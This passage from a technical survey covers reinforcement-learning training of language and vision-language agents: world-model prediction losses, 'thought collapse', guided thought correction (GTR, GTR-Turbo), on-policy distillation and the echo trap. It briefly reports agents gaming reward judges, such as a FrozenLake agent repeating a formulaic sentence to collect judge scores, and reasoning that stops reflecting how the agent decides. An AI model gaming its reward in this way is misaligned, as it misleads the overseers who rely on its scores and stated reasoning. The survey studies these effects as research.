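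With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECHO's loss lowered both question-answering averages under GRPO and PPO, but raised both under RLOO, a related algorithm. It never lowered either average in models with 3 billion parameters or more. Ran and colleagues attribute the drops to irrelevant content in the observations. Limited capacity may also contribute, as Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that prediction and action compete more in smaller models. Search also suits this loss poorly, because predicting a retrieved passage from a query is close to memorising an encyclopaedia.

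DGS-WM scores a sentence's usefulness by what the agent did next, so if the agent relies on a misleading sentence, the method selects that sentence as a target. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures correlation, not whether the sentence caused a better decision.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* and replace the observation with a new text. In their method, agent-authored world modelling (AAWM), the agent in each situation writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search over recorded episodes finds evidence on each. A larger model then writes a short account that corrects the mistaken beliefs and answers the questions where it can. The agent trains on these accounts, then on 32 demonstrations, and finally with GRPO.

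On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 74.0% without world modelling, 76.8% after learning to predict observations, and 83.1% with AAWM. On WebShop, the figures were 59.4%, 67.2% and 73.4%. The gains on ALFWorld were largest for tasks such as cooling an object before putting it away, where the relevant facts are spread over several turns.

Some of this advantage may come from the larger, 30-billion-parameter model that wrote the AAWM targets on ALFWorld, since the agent in the comparison learned from raw observations. The results before GRPO again show that a separate stage of word-for-word prediction can hurt the agent. After the 32 demonstrations, the 1.5B agent succeeded on 12.0% of ALFWorld tasks if it had skipped world modelling, but on only 3.1% if it had first learned to predict observations. With AAWM, it succeeded on 24.7%.

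### Do the predictions have to be right?

All these methods assume that an agent acts better because it knows what its actions will do. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They used RWML's prediction stage, without later training on task rewards, and changed only the reward.

In one version, Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for predictions close to the true next observation, as in RWML. In another, the target was a real observation from a different moment in the data, so it had the right style but usually the wrong content. In the last version, a coin flip decided the reward. Che and colleagues then tested each model as an agent on ALFWorld, with 64 attempts per task and a list of the possible actions in the prompt. A separate language model judged how often each trained model's predictions were correct.

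| Reward in training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Correct predictions | Turns without a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 63.3% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 19.5% |

Training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 percentage points. Mismatched observations produced 89% of that gain, even though they made the model's predictions much worse than before training, and the coin flip produced 73%. Correct content accounted for a small part of the gain in pass@1, and it didn't increase the number of tasks the agent could solve within 64 attempts.

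When the prompt didn't list the possible actions, true observations gave the lowest pass@1, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for the coin flip. In ScienceWorld, true observations gave the highest pass@1 but the lowest pass@64 of the trained models, although all scores there were very low. Che and colleagues also tried the coin flip on a vision-language agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in a web-browsing test, where its pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%.

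It is strange that random rewards help at all, because a coin flip favours no response over any other and the updates should roughly cancel out over time. Che and colleagues found that the trained models considered more alternatives before acting and spent much less time in loops. With the list of actions, coin-flip training cut the share of turns spent repeating a cycle from 24.7% to 1.9%. The untrained model also failed to produce a valid action on almost two thirds of its turns, so it could improve a lot without understanding households any better. These measurements don't explain why random rewards produced the changes.

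The audit is strong evidence against crediting RWML's first-stage gain, from 13.0% to 32.6%, to better knowledge of the environment. It is less informative about the further gain from 81.0% to 87.9% after training on task rewards. Testing whether such knowledge explains this further gain would require putting the mismatched and random versions through the same second stage.

The audit also covered only methods that train prediction as a separate task. Besides RWML's method, Che and colleagues tested a form of distillation in which a teacher that can see the next observation guides the model's predictions, and they found similar results. They didn't test ECHO or PaW, which add prediction as an auxiliary loss while training the agent on task rewards.

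Lu and colleagues ran a comparable control for PaW and got a different result. With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GRPO reached 70.0% success, PaW with shuffled pairs of actions and observations 72.2%, and PaW with the correct pairs 77.9%. With random tokens as targets, success was 69.8%. On WebShop, shuffling removed nearly all of the gain. The two studies are compatible because their baselines differ. Che and colleagues compared against an untrained model, which might learn to avoid loops and invalid actions from any further training. Lu and colleagues' baseline had already learned most of that through GRPO, so PaW's gain depended much more on correct observations.

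## Thought collapse in vision-language agents, and supervising the thoughts

World-modelling methods such as PaW give the agent's observations a training target, but its thoughts are still trained only through the reward for its actions. In *GTR*, Wei and colleagues reported a failure that can develop under these conditions, which they called thought collapse. When they trained vision-language agents with PPO, the agents' thoughts quickly lost their variety, stopped matching the image and led to illegal moves.

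### What collapsed thoughts look like

At two points during training on Points24, the agent wrote the same sentence, "I should append '10' to the current formula", in different situations and played "10" each time. When that move is illegal, the agent sees the same image again and will probably make the same mistake, so repeated illegal moves can use up most of a twenty-turn episode.

Other collapsed episodes are less uniform. The four cards stay the same throughout an episode, but in one example the agent read them as 10, 6, 5 and 9 on the first turn, as 10, 5, 4 and 8 on the second, and as 10, 5, 7 and 8 on the third. Every thought listed the cards, gave an equation that supposedly equals 24, and named the next symbol. Some equations were correct for the misread cards, such as (10−8)*(5+7), but others were wrong even for those, such as (10−5)*4+8, which equals 28. The agent's first three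 symbols happened to be legal, but its next seven were all illegal.

In ALFWorld, a collapsed agent that had to put a keychain in a safe kept writing, in slightly different words each turn, that the image contained no useful information, and then chose "look" again.

Thought collapse includes both repeating one sentence and filling a fixed template with details unrelated to the image. Counting distinct thoughts would detect the repeated sentence but could miss the template. Text-only agents can fail in similar ways.

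### Model size, training time and task length

Wei and colleagues first checked whether the collapse happened because the model was too small or the training too short. They trained LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and doubled the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Both models collapsed and did not recover. Too little training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the 13B model is less than twice the size of the 7B model, so the test is weak evidence about much larger models.

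The LLaVA results are weak evidence of lost ability because the 7B agent rarely succeeded to begin with. Its success rate fell from 3.0% to 2.5%, while its average return rose slightly, from −15.3 to −13.0. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much clearer evidence from a later experiment. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B won 22.0% of its Points24 games. After a further 30,000 steps of plain PPO, it won 3.5%, and its average return had fallen from −3.2 to −13.3.

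Collapse was rare in the shorter card games, which usually take five steps or fewer. PPO raised the LLaVA agent's success rate from 59.5% to 90.5% on NumberLine, from 39.0% to 48.0% on EZPoints and from 25.5% to 40.1% on blackjack. The results on ALFWorld were more like those on Points24. Wei and colleagues removed ALFWorld's written scene descriptions because agents relied on them and neglected the image. Without this text, success and returns declined during PPO training, and the best success rate was 4%, compared with 6% before training.

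They concluded that the action-only reward was the cause, because it lets reasoning errors accumulate over a long and difficult task. They reached this conclusion by elimination, showing that two other explanations fit poorly, but they didn't test the reward directly.

### Guided Thought Reinforcement

Their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), uses a second vision-language model to correct the agent's thoughts during training. For most experiments this corrector was GPT-4o, a commercial model. Training on Points24 repeats these steps:

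1. The agent looks at the image and writes a thought and an action. The game carries out the action and returns a reward, as usual.
2. The corrector looks at the same image and reads the thought. It checks whether the agent has read the cards correctly, whether its planned formula equals 24, and whether the next symbol fits the plan. To find valid formulas, it can call a short program that lists every solution for a given set of cards.
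3. If the thought is wrong, the corrector writes a better one. The system stores this reference thought together with the situation in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
4. After collecting a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of turns, the system updates the agent with PPO on the batch and with supervised fine-tuning on thoughts sampled from $\mathcal{D}$.

The combined objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[L_{\text{PPO}}(s,a)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,\hat z)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\hat z_i \mid s, \hat z_{<i})\Big]$$

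where $\hat z$ is the reference thought and $\hat z_i$ is its $i$-th token. The second term is ordinary imitation. It makes the reference thought more probable whatever reward the agent received.

Both supervised learning and PPO train the thoughts in this method, although Wei and colleagues describe it as supervised learning for thoughts and PPO for actions. Their PPO calculation includes the log-probability of the thought, with a weight of 0.5 on Points24 and 0.2 on ALFWorld. The action reward therefore still changes the thoughts, while the corrections pull them towards accurate reasoning.

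PPO discards its batch after each round because it needs fresh episodes, but GTR keeps every correction since the start of training for its imitation term. This technique comes from imitation learning research and is called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger). If GTR kept only the latest round's corrections, the agent could forget earlier lessons.

GTR also gives the agent a small reward for replies in a valid format and applies a repetition penalty during text generation to discourage it from reusing the same tokens. It ends an episode early if the cards have no solution or if earlier moves have made 24 unreachable. In ALFWorld, it ends an episode early when the agent keeps repeating an action that has no effect.

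On Points24, the LLaVA agent won 17.5% of games with GTR. Imitating the corrected thoughts without PPO gave 11.0%, so more than half of the improvement over the original 3.0% came from imitation. GPT-4o, the corrector, won 13.5% when it played by itself with the formula program and 2.5% without it. If each figure comes from 200 games, as in Zhai and colleagues' tests, the GTR agent won 35, GPT-4o with the program won 27, and the imitation-only agent won 22. The GTR agent's lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance. But in the later Qwen experiments, the agent trained with GTR reached 44.5% with GPT-4o as corrector, which leaves little doubt that an agent can end up playing much better than its corrector.

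The opposite happened on ALFWorld, where GPT-4o completed 42% of the tasks but the Qwen agent trained on its corrections completed only 16% at its best.

### Changing or removing parts of GTR

The method needs a capable corrector. With GPT-4o as the corrector, the LLaVA agent reached 17.5%, but with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B it reached only 6.5%. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL failed to produce usable corrections, and the agent won no games. Removing GPT-4o's formula program also prevented any improvement. The agent kept some of its ability to read cards, but its reasoning was illogical and unconnected to its moves.

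Wei and colleagues also tried reducing the guidance gradually, hoping the agent would imitate good reasoning at first and explore freely later. As the weight of the imitation loss fell, progress stalled and the thoughts began to collapse again, even though the agent had already learned to reason better.

Without DAgger, the agent improved early on but then made little further progress. Training it to imitate both the corrector's thoughts and actions also gave poor results. GPT-4o sometimes approved a thought and an action that contradicted each other, and imitation reinforced the mismatch. Imitating the actions also left the agent less free to change its own in response to the game's rewards.

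### Scoring thoughts instead of rewriting them

An approach that needs fewer resources is to have a model score each thought and add the score to the reward. When Wei and colleagues tried this on Points24, the average return rose somewhat but the success rate did not. Rule-based scores did no better.

They argue that a score gives too little guidance, that strong models learn to exploit it, and that a weak agent seldom earns a good one to learn from. The last problem is typical of policy gradients, which reinforce only what the agent already writes. If the agent misreads the king as a 7 in every attempt, scoring can discourage each wrong reading but never shows the agent the right one. A correction does so immediately.

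Scores can still work when the judge has better information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language agent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on five tasks, including Sokoban, a version of FrozenLake without slipping, and robot-arm control. They required each thought to describe the current state and predict the next one. For four of the tasks, a language model then compared these statements with the simulator's own record of where everything was. If $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ measure how well the description and the prediction match, the additional reward for the turn is

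$$r_t^{\text{thought}} = 0.5\, m_t + 0.5\, m_{t+1}$$

An agent that describes the scene correctly but predicts the wrong next state earns 0.5 for that turn. The table shows the average score over all five tasks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Actions without thoughts | 0.28 |
| Free-form thoughts | 0.67 |
| Thoughts that describe and predict the state | 0.76 |
| The same, with judge scores and turn-level credit | 0.82 |

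The last row combines the judge scores with a method that calculates an advantage for each turn before dividing the credit among the turn's tokens. In training, the judge scores alone consistently improved on the version in the fourth row, while turn-level credit alone gave less reliable gains.

The agents also learned to exploit the judge. In FrozenLake, where a gift marks the goal, an agent late in training wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in very different situations. To counter this, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's statements with the true positions item by item and applied a penalty of 0.1 when a sentence was one of the agent's most frequent and was mostly wrong. More generally, training directly on thoughts may make them a less reliable record of how the agent decides.

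In *VAGEN*, thoughts became shorter and more formulaic whether or not the judge scored them, even as the agents improved at their tasks. A loss of variety is therefore not enough to diagnose thought collapse. An agent that always writes "The player will move left, then push the box left" is reasoning well if the box is to the player's left.

Another way to limit exploitation is to reward good reasoning only when the answer is also right. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images rather than act over several turns, multiplies the scores for correctly deciding whether to think, the quality of the thinking and the answer. If any of the three is zero, the model receives only the small part of the reward that depends on format. For an agent that wins 3% of its games, however, multiplying by the final result would make the thought reward as sparse as the original reward.

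### GTR-Turbo and a teacher made from the agent's own past

GTR is slow and expensive because GPT-4o must check every turn. Training the LLaVA agent for 15,000 steps took 86 hours and cost about $147 in fees. GTR-Turbo replaces GPT-4o with a teacher built from the agent's own checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each update.

The simplest way to combine checkpoints is to average each parameter. GTR-Turbo instead uses TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge"), which takes the parameter changes in each checkpoint and drops the smallest ones. For each parameter, it then checks whether the increases or the decreases have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose a parameter has changed by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 in three checkpoints. The increases add up to 0.6 and the decrease is only 0.3, so TIES averages the two increases and gets +0.3. A plain average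 of all three changes would give +0.1.

Merging is meant to partly cancel the random errors in individual checkpoints. When Wei and colleagues merged all earlier checkpoints at each stage of a Points24 run, the merged model played better and more consistently than the latest checkpoint. The checkpoints came from a GTR run, so GPT-4o had helped to produce them. The full GTR-Turbo experiments did not use GPT-4o.

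The teacher can guide the agent in two ways. In the supervised variant, it looks at the same image as the agent and writes its own thought, which the agent learns to imitate as in GTR. In the KL variant, it writes nothing and only calculates how probable it finds the agent's thought. The reward for turn $t$ becomes

$$r'_t = r_t - \beta \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z_l \mid s, z_{<l})}{\pi_{\text{merged}}(z_l \mid s, z_{<l})}\right)$$

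where $L$ is the number of tokens in the thought and $\beta = 1$. For example, if the agent gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the penalty is $\log 1.25$, or about 0.22. This needs only one pass through the teacher model, which is much faster than generating text.

The maximum with zero is important because a KL estimate from one sampled thought can be negative, even though the true divergence never is. Without this limit, the agent could earn extra reward by making the estimate more and more negative, and in one experiment this drove it away from the teacher.

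The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Points24. The costs cover only the fees or the additional graphics processor for the teacher.

| Training | Success rate | Time | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.0% | – | – |
| Plain PPO | 3.5% | 86 hours | $0 |
| GTR with GPT-4o | 44.5% | 191 hours | $308 |
| GTR-Turbo, supervised | 48.0% | 168 hours | $217 |
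| GTR-Turbo, KL | 53.5% | 89 hours | $115 |

The KL variant took less than half as long as GTR and cost 63% less. The ranking of the three guided methods is less certain than their lead over PPO. With 200 test games each, the difference between 44.5% and 48.0% could easily be due to chance, and that between 44.5% and 53.5% would be a little under two standard errors.

On ALFWorld, the KL variant of GTR-Turbo scored 15%, about the same as GTR's 16%. It took 78 hours instead of 164, and its additional cost was about $101 instead of $146. GPT-4o already has a good deal of knowledge about household tasks that GTR-Turbo has to learn by exploring.

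GTR-Turbo's teacher is made from the agent's own past, so it can't supply knowledge that the agent never had. Wei and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the starting model succeeds less than 5% of the time. The original LLaVA agent started at 3.0%, so GTR-Turbo might not have helped in the case that first revealed thought collapse.

### Distillation over many turns

The KL variant of GTR-Turbo is closely related to on-policy distillation, in which the agent (the student) generates an episode and a stronger model (the teacher) scores every token by the probability it assigns to that token. The student gets detailed feedback on the situations its own behaviour leads to, whereas imitating the teacher's episodes would train it only on situations the teacher reaches.

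On-policy distillation works less well over many turns than for single answers, because an early mistake changes everything the agent sees afterwards. If the agent takes the wrong object from a drawer on turn two, the teacher may have to judge turn fifteen of an episode that it would never have produced. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that teachers assign lower and lower probability to the student's text as an episode goes on, and that longer training doesn't solve the problem. *TCOD* (2026) reports that the student can diverge further from the teacher during training while the student's success rate collapses. Feedback on every token, including the thoughts, therefore doesn't always prevent degradation.

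The remedies either keep episodes closer to situations the teacher handles well or rely on the teacher less elsewhere. *TCOD* starts with short episodes and gradually lengthens them. The turn-level method has the teacher take some of the turns early in training and later leaves them all to the student. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) selects which turns to supervise and how strongly, since the teacher's guidance may be misleading after an early mistake.

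The distillation loss is defined as an average over text the student would write, but when the teacher takes some of the turns, some of the text comes from the teacher. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by weighting the teacher's tokens by the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

The turn-level method's schedule need not contradict GTR's finding that reducing the guidance brought the collapse back. GTR's schedule weakened the training signal on the thoughts, whereas the turn-level method hands turns over to the student, and the teacher continues to rate the student's text even after the student has taken over all of them. GTR-Turbo may avoid part of the mismatch because its teacher is a merge of recent versions of the student.

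### Do unscored thoughts cause the collapse?

GTR's success doesn't by itself show that the missing feedback on thoughts caused the collapse, because GTR also adds format rewards, early endings and outside knowledge. In GTR-Turbo's Points24 comparison, every method ended hopeless episodes early, but plain PPO still collapsed, so early endings alone don't prevent collapse. GTR-Turbo prevented it without GPT-4o, so outside knowledge isn't necessary if the starting model is reasonably good. The effect of the format reward is harder to rule out, since Wei and colleagues don't report a run that adds only this reward to PPO.

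The table compares the training runs that bear most directly on the question.

| Training | Signal on the thoughts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on Points24 | None | Collapse |
| PPO on Points24 with a fixed teacher | Closeness to the starting model | Collapse |
| GTR with fading guidance | Corrections that lose weight | Collapse returns |
| GTR and GTR-Turbo on Points24 | Corrections or a merged teacher | Steady improvement |
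| PPO on short card games | None | Improvement, little collapse |
| PPO on a phone-control benchmark | None | 75.0% success |

The run with the fixed teacher used the starting model as the teacher instead of the merged model. The agent's thoughts received a training signal on every turn, but their quality, as rated by a separate language model, still fell sharply. The teacher apparently has to improve along with the agent, because a training signal on the thoughts isn't enough by itself.

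The last two rows show that agents can do well even when nothing evaluates their thoughts. On the phone-control benchmark Android in the Wild, PPO with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B outperformed the specialised method DigiRL (71.9%), although GTR-Turbo reached 80.2% and its reasoning was rated higher. Other vision-language agents have also improved greatly under sparse rewards. They include the free-form agents in *VAGEN* and an agent in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which rose from 1.56% to 81.25% on EZPoints.

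GTR also helped on EZPoints, where there was little collapse to prevent. The LLaVA agent reached a success rate of 94.5% with GTR, compared with 48.0% with PPO. Part of GTR's advantage on Points24 may therefore come from having a good teacher rather than from preventing collapse.

A typical thought in Points24 ends by naming the next symbol, which nearly determines the action. Training the agent on a corrected thought with GTR therefore also trains it on the correct move. The agent gets a worked example on every turn instead of a reward at the end of the game. GTR's success could come from supervising the reasoning, from providing much more information about the moves, or from both.

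An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by rewarding every correct symbol in Points24 immediately while leaving the thoughts unscored. If the collapse disappeared, the sparse reward would be the main cause. If the thoughts still deteriorated, the case against action-only rewards would be much stronger. For now, the most plausible explanation is that leaving thoughts unscored makes collapse possible, and it happens when episodes are long and wins are too rare to keep the reasoning accurate.

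### When a reward for outcomes favours thinking

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, use a simple model to study why reinforcement learning would encourage thoughts that earn no reward themselves. The agent is in a situation $s$ and has a thought state $m$, which for a language model is roughly the reasoning it has written so far. On each step it either acts, which may change $s$ and earn a reward, or thinks, which changes only $m$.

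In this model, the best possible policy never thinks. Thinking delays the reward, so an agent that already knows the right action in every situation should take it immediately. Thinking is useful only to an agent that acts better after some thoughts than after others.

Let $v_\pi(s, m)$ be the expected return from situation $s$ with thought state $m$. A thought that changes $m$ to $m'$ earns nothing and takes one step, so its value is $\gamma\, v_\pi(s, m')$. Hanna and Corrado prove that if an agent would currently act, exact policy improvement switches it to thinking only if

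$$v_\pi(s, m') > v_\pi(s, m)$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the best immediate action is worth 0.50. The agent should think first if a thought would raise the expected return to 0.60, which is worth 0.54 after discounting, but it should act immediately if the thought would raise the return only to 0.55, which is worth 0.495.

The starting model therefore matters, because reinforcement learning encourages thinking if the model already tends to act better after thinking. Hanna and Corrado checked this condition by asking eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 5.1% correctly on its own and 96.1% when the prompt included the correct intermediate sums, and all the other models improved too. Those sums left only one addition to do, so the result shows that models benefit from correct thoughts but doesn't show that their own thoughts are good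 enough to help.

They also built a small grid world in which an agent had to visit one corner and then the opposite one. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had learned to walk to the first corner after the signal "A" and to the second after "B". If it could produce these signals itself, as a kind of thought, it learned the combined task much faster. It learned to write "A", walk to the first corner, write "B" and walk to the second. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task, whether or not they could produce the signals.

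The theory fits the LLaVA agent on Points24 fairly well. If the agent usually misreads the cards in its thoughts, thinking doesn't improve its play, and the reward does little to preserve the content of those thoughts. But the theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to postpone a penalty, and Points24 penalises illegal moves. The prompt also requires a thought on every turn, so the agent chooses what to think, not whether to think.

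The collapse of the Qwen agent's thoughts is harder to explain this way. The agent won 22.0% of its games before reinforcement learning, so its thoughts were probably helping. The theorem describes exact improvement, but PPO estimates each update from a limited number of noisy episodes, and that noise could make useful thoughts disappear.

Outcome rewards can also make thoughts irrelevant without lowering success. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained text models on single-answer puzzles and measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model then gave to its final answer. Their measure is

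$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model has effectively decided before it starts to reason, all the $p_k$ are about the same and the measure is close to zero.

With Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell during training on 19 of 40 tasks, although accuracy generally improved. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. On the other tasks, reasoning added about 18 percentage points to the improvement. So meaningless thoughts do little harm when a task doesn't require thinking. They can do much more harm in Points24, where the agent has to read four cards and plan a formula.

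Yu and colleagues found two remedies that resemble those for agents. On eight tasks where the measure was close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised it to about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. Adding the measure itself to the reward also made the reasoning matter more, without reducing accuracy. But on tasks where the model almost never succeeded, this extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy because, like the judge scores in Points24, it contains no information about how to solve the task.

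## Repetitive reasoning and reasoning that ignores the input

Agents that read only text can also lose the connection between their reasoning and their situation. Two studies with many of the same authors describe two forms of this problem. In the echo trap, an agent that learns from its own episodes settles into repeating the same reasoning, and its performance eventually drops. In template collapse, the agent's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same task but no longer depends on the task. Measuring how varied the text is can reveal an echo trap but can miss template collapse.

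### The echo trap

Wang and colleagues described the echo trap in *RAGEN*. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on Sokoban, FrozenLake and a game called Bandit, and the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is higher (0.25), but it usually gives less than Phoenix on a single try.

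On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed, though the collapse came later with PPO than with GRPO. On WebShop, they started well and kept improving with both algorithms, probably because the model already knew a lot about products and shopping.

The collapse was clear in the Bandit thoughts. Before training, the model in one thought associated the dragon with strength and reliability and the phoenix with speed and creativity. In another, it guessed from the names that Phoenix would give higher rewards. At step 150, the thoughts were near copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no real justification. Wang and colleagues think training amplifies shortcuts the model already has. If a phrase appears in a rewarded attempt, the update makes it more probable, so it appears in more attempts in the next batch and gets reinforced again.

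Dragon is the better option, so the agent had found the right answer and had little reason to keep reasoning about a question that never changes. The Bandit examples clearly show the repetition, but they are weak evidence that the repetition did harm.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that appear before the collapse, including the reward spread (the standard deviation of the rewards from several attempts at the same task) and the size of the gradient. The table lists the events in order, with reward figures from PPO runs.

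| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |
| FrozenLake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |

The reward spread gave 50 steps' warning in FrozenLake but none in Sokoban. Once the gradient spiked, even small updates could change the loss drastically, and recovery was unlikely.

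A falling reward spread is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent has mastered the task or that it has stopped solving it. For a pass-or-fail reward, the spread equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at both 5% and 95%. In FrozenLake, the spread fell while the agent was performing close to its best.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a related failure in a model that learns to simulate environments. The developers split each trajectory into several training samples that shared long opening passages, and training quickly collapsed. Using only one turn from each trajectory solved the problem. Near-duplicate samples may therefore harm training even when they don't come from an agent repeating itself.

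### Shrinking and invented reasoning

Thoughts also got shorter during training. By step 200, the average thought in Bandit had shrunk from 66 tokens to 18, and in Sokoban from 307 to 90. Thoughts stayed longer, at 31 tokens, in a version of Bandit where the option with the cautious-sounding name is the risky one.

How much reasoning helps an agent depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on Bandit with options named Teacher and Engineer, then tested them with options named Librarian and Trader. Agents with thoughts scored 100% and agents without thoughts scored 81%. With misleading names, the scores were 68% and 56%. In Sokoban, agents with thoughts solved 21.5% of the puzzles and agents without thoughts solved 20.7%. When the test used unfamiliar symbols for walls and boxes, agents with thoughts solved 18.8% and agents without thoughts solved 26.2%.

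Some of the remaining thoughts were also wrong. In one three-turn Sokoban episode, the agent first wrote that it had reached the target, although it was standing directly below the box. On the second turn, it planned to push a box on its left, but there was no box there. Its moves happened to take it to the correct side of the box, and on the third turn it pushed the box onto the target. Training then reinforces the two false thoughts along with the winning push.

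Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning fades because a sparse, delayed reward is the same whether the agent succeeds through coherent reasoning or through trial and error. This fits the Sokoban episode, but thoughts also got shorter in Bandit, where the reward comes immediately after a single choice, so delay can't be the whole explanation. In both games the reward doesn't depend on the thought, and as Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts, such a reward preserves thinking only if the thinking leads to better actions.

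The small model could learn Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from a search program raised its success rate to 74.6%, while the best version of reinforcement learning reached 20.3%. On FrozenLake, where moves often slip, the results were almost equal, with 23% for fine-tuning and 21.8% for reinforcement learning.

### StarPO-S

Wang and colleagues call their basic training method StarPO and the stabilised version StarPO-S. The stabilised version makes three changes.

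- It ranks the starting positions in each batch by reward spread and trains only on those with the highest spread. A position that the agent solves in eight of sixteen attempts stays in, while one that it always or never solves drops out.
- It uses a critic, as in PPO.
- It removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. An output with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 can then gain from rising to 0.128 on one batch instead of 0.12.

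In FrozenLake with PPO, training without the filter stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the rollouts (attempts collected for training) extended this to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse in runs of up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues chose to keep 25% by default, though they caution that such strict filtering may not suit every task. GRPO remained less stable and benefited only modestly. On WebShop, the filter made little difference because the reward spread was already high.

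Removing the KL penalty and raising the clipping limit also improved success and delayed collapse, so the filter accounts for only part of StarPO-S's improvement. Agents trained on new episodes for every update also learned faster than agents that reused each batch for five or ten updates.

### How varied reasoning can ignore the input

A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, argued that the usual measure of variety misses an important failure. Let $X$ be everything the agent has in its context before it writes a thought, and let $Z$ be the thought. Monitoring tools usually estimate the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$, which measures how much the thoughts vary when the input stays the same. It doesn't show whether the thoughts change when the input changes. For that, Wang and colleagues use the mutual information between the two:

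$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the thought given its input, and $p(z)$ is its average probability over all inputs. If a thought is just as likely whatever the agent sees, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety in the agent's thoughts is the variety due to differences between inputs plus the variety that remains when the input is fixed.

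Suppose an agent sees only two inputs, equally often. The box is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent has four possible thoughts, A to D, and chooses with equal probability among those it uses for a given input. The table gives the three quantities in bits.

| Box on the left | Box on the right | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C or D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
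| A | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B | A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the four | Any of the four | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each thought reveals where the box is. If training moves the agent to the third row, its thoughts no longer contain information about the box, but the conditional entropy is still 1 bit. In the fourth row it rises to 2 bits, which a developer could mistake for healthy exploration. The third and fourth rows are both examples of template collapse. In the second row the entropy is zero, but the reasoning fits the input perfectly. Low entropy correctly indicates a problem only in the bottom row.

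The Points24 thoughts that followed a fixed pattern but listed different wrong cards each time are probably a real case of this kind.

### A retrieval test for dependence on the input

There are too many possible thoughts to calculate the mutual information exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by checking whether a thought can be matched to the input that produced it.

For a batch of eight puzzles with sixteen thoughts each, the model calculates how probable each of the 128 thoughts would be after each puzzle, giving 1,024 scores. The test then assigns each thought to the puzzle that makes it most probable. If the agent's reasoning depends on the puzzle, most thoughts are matched to the puzzle they were generated for. Under complete template collapse, only one in eight is matched correctly, the same as guessing. With 64 puzzles, guessing would be correct about 1.6% of the time.

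A second estimate uses the probabilities themselves. For a thought of $|z|$ tokens from input $x_i$ in a batch of $P$ inputs, it is

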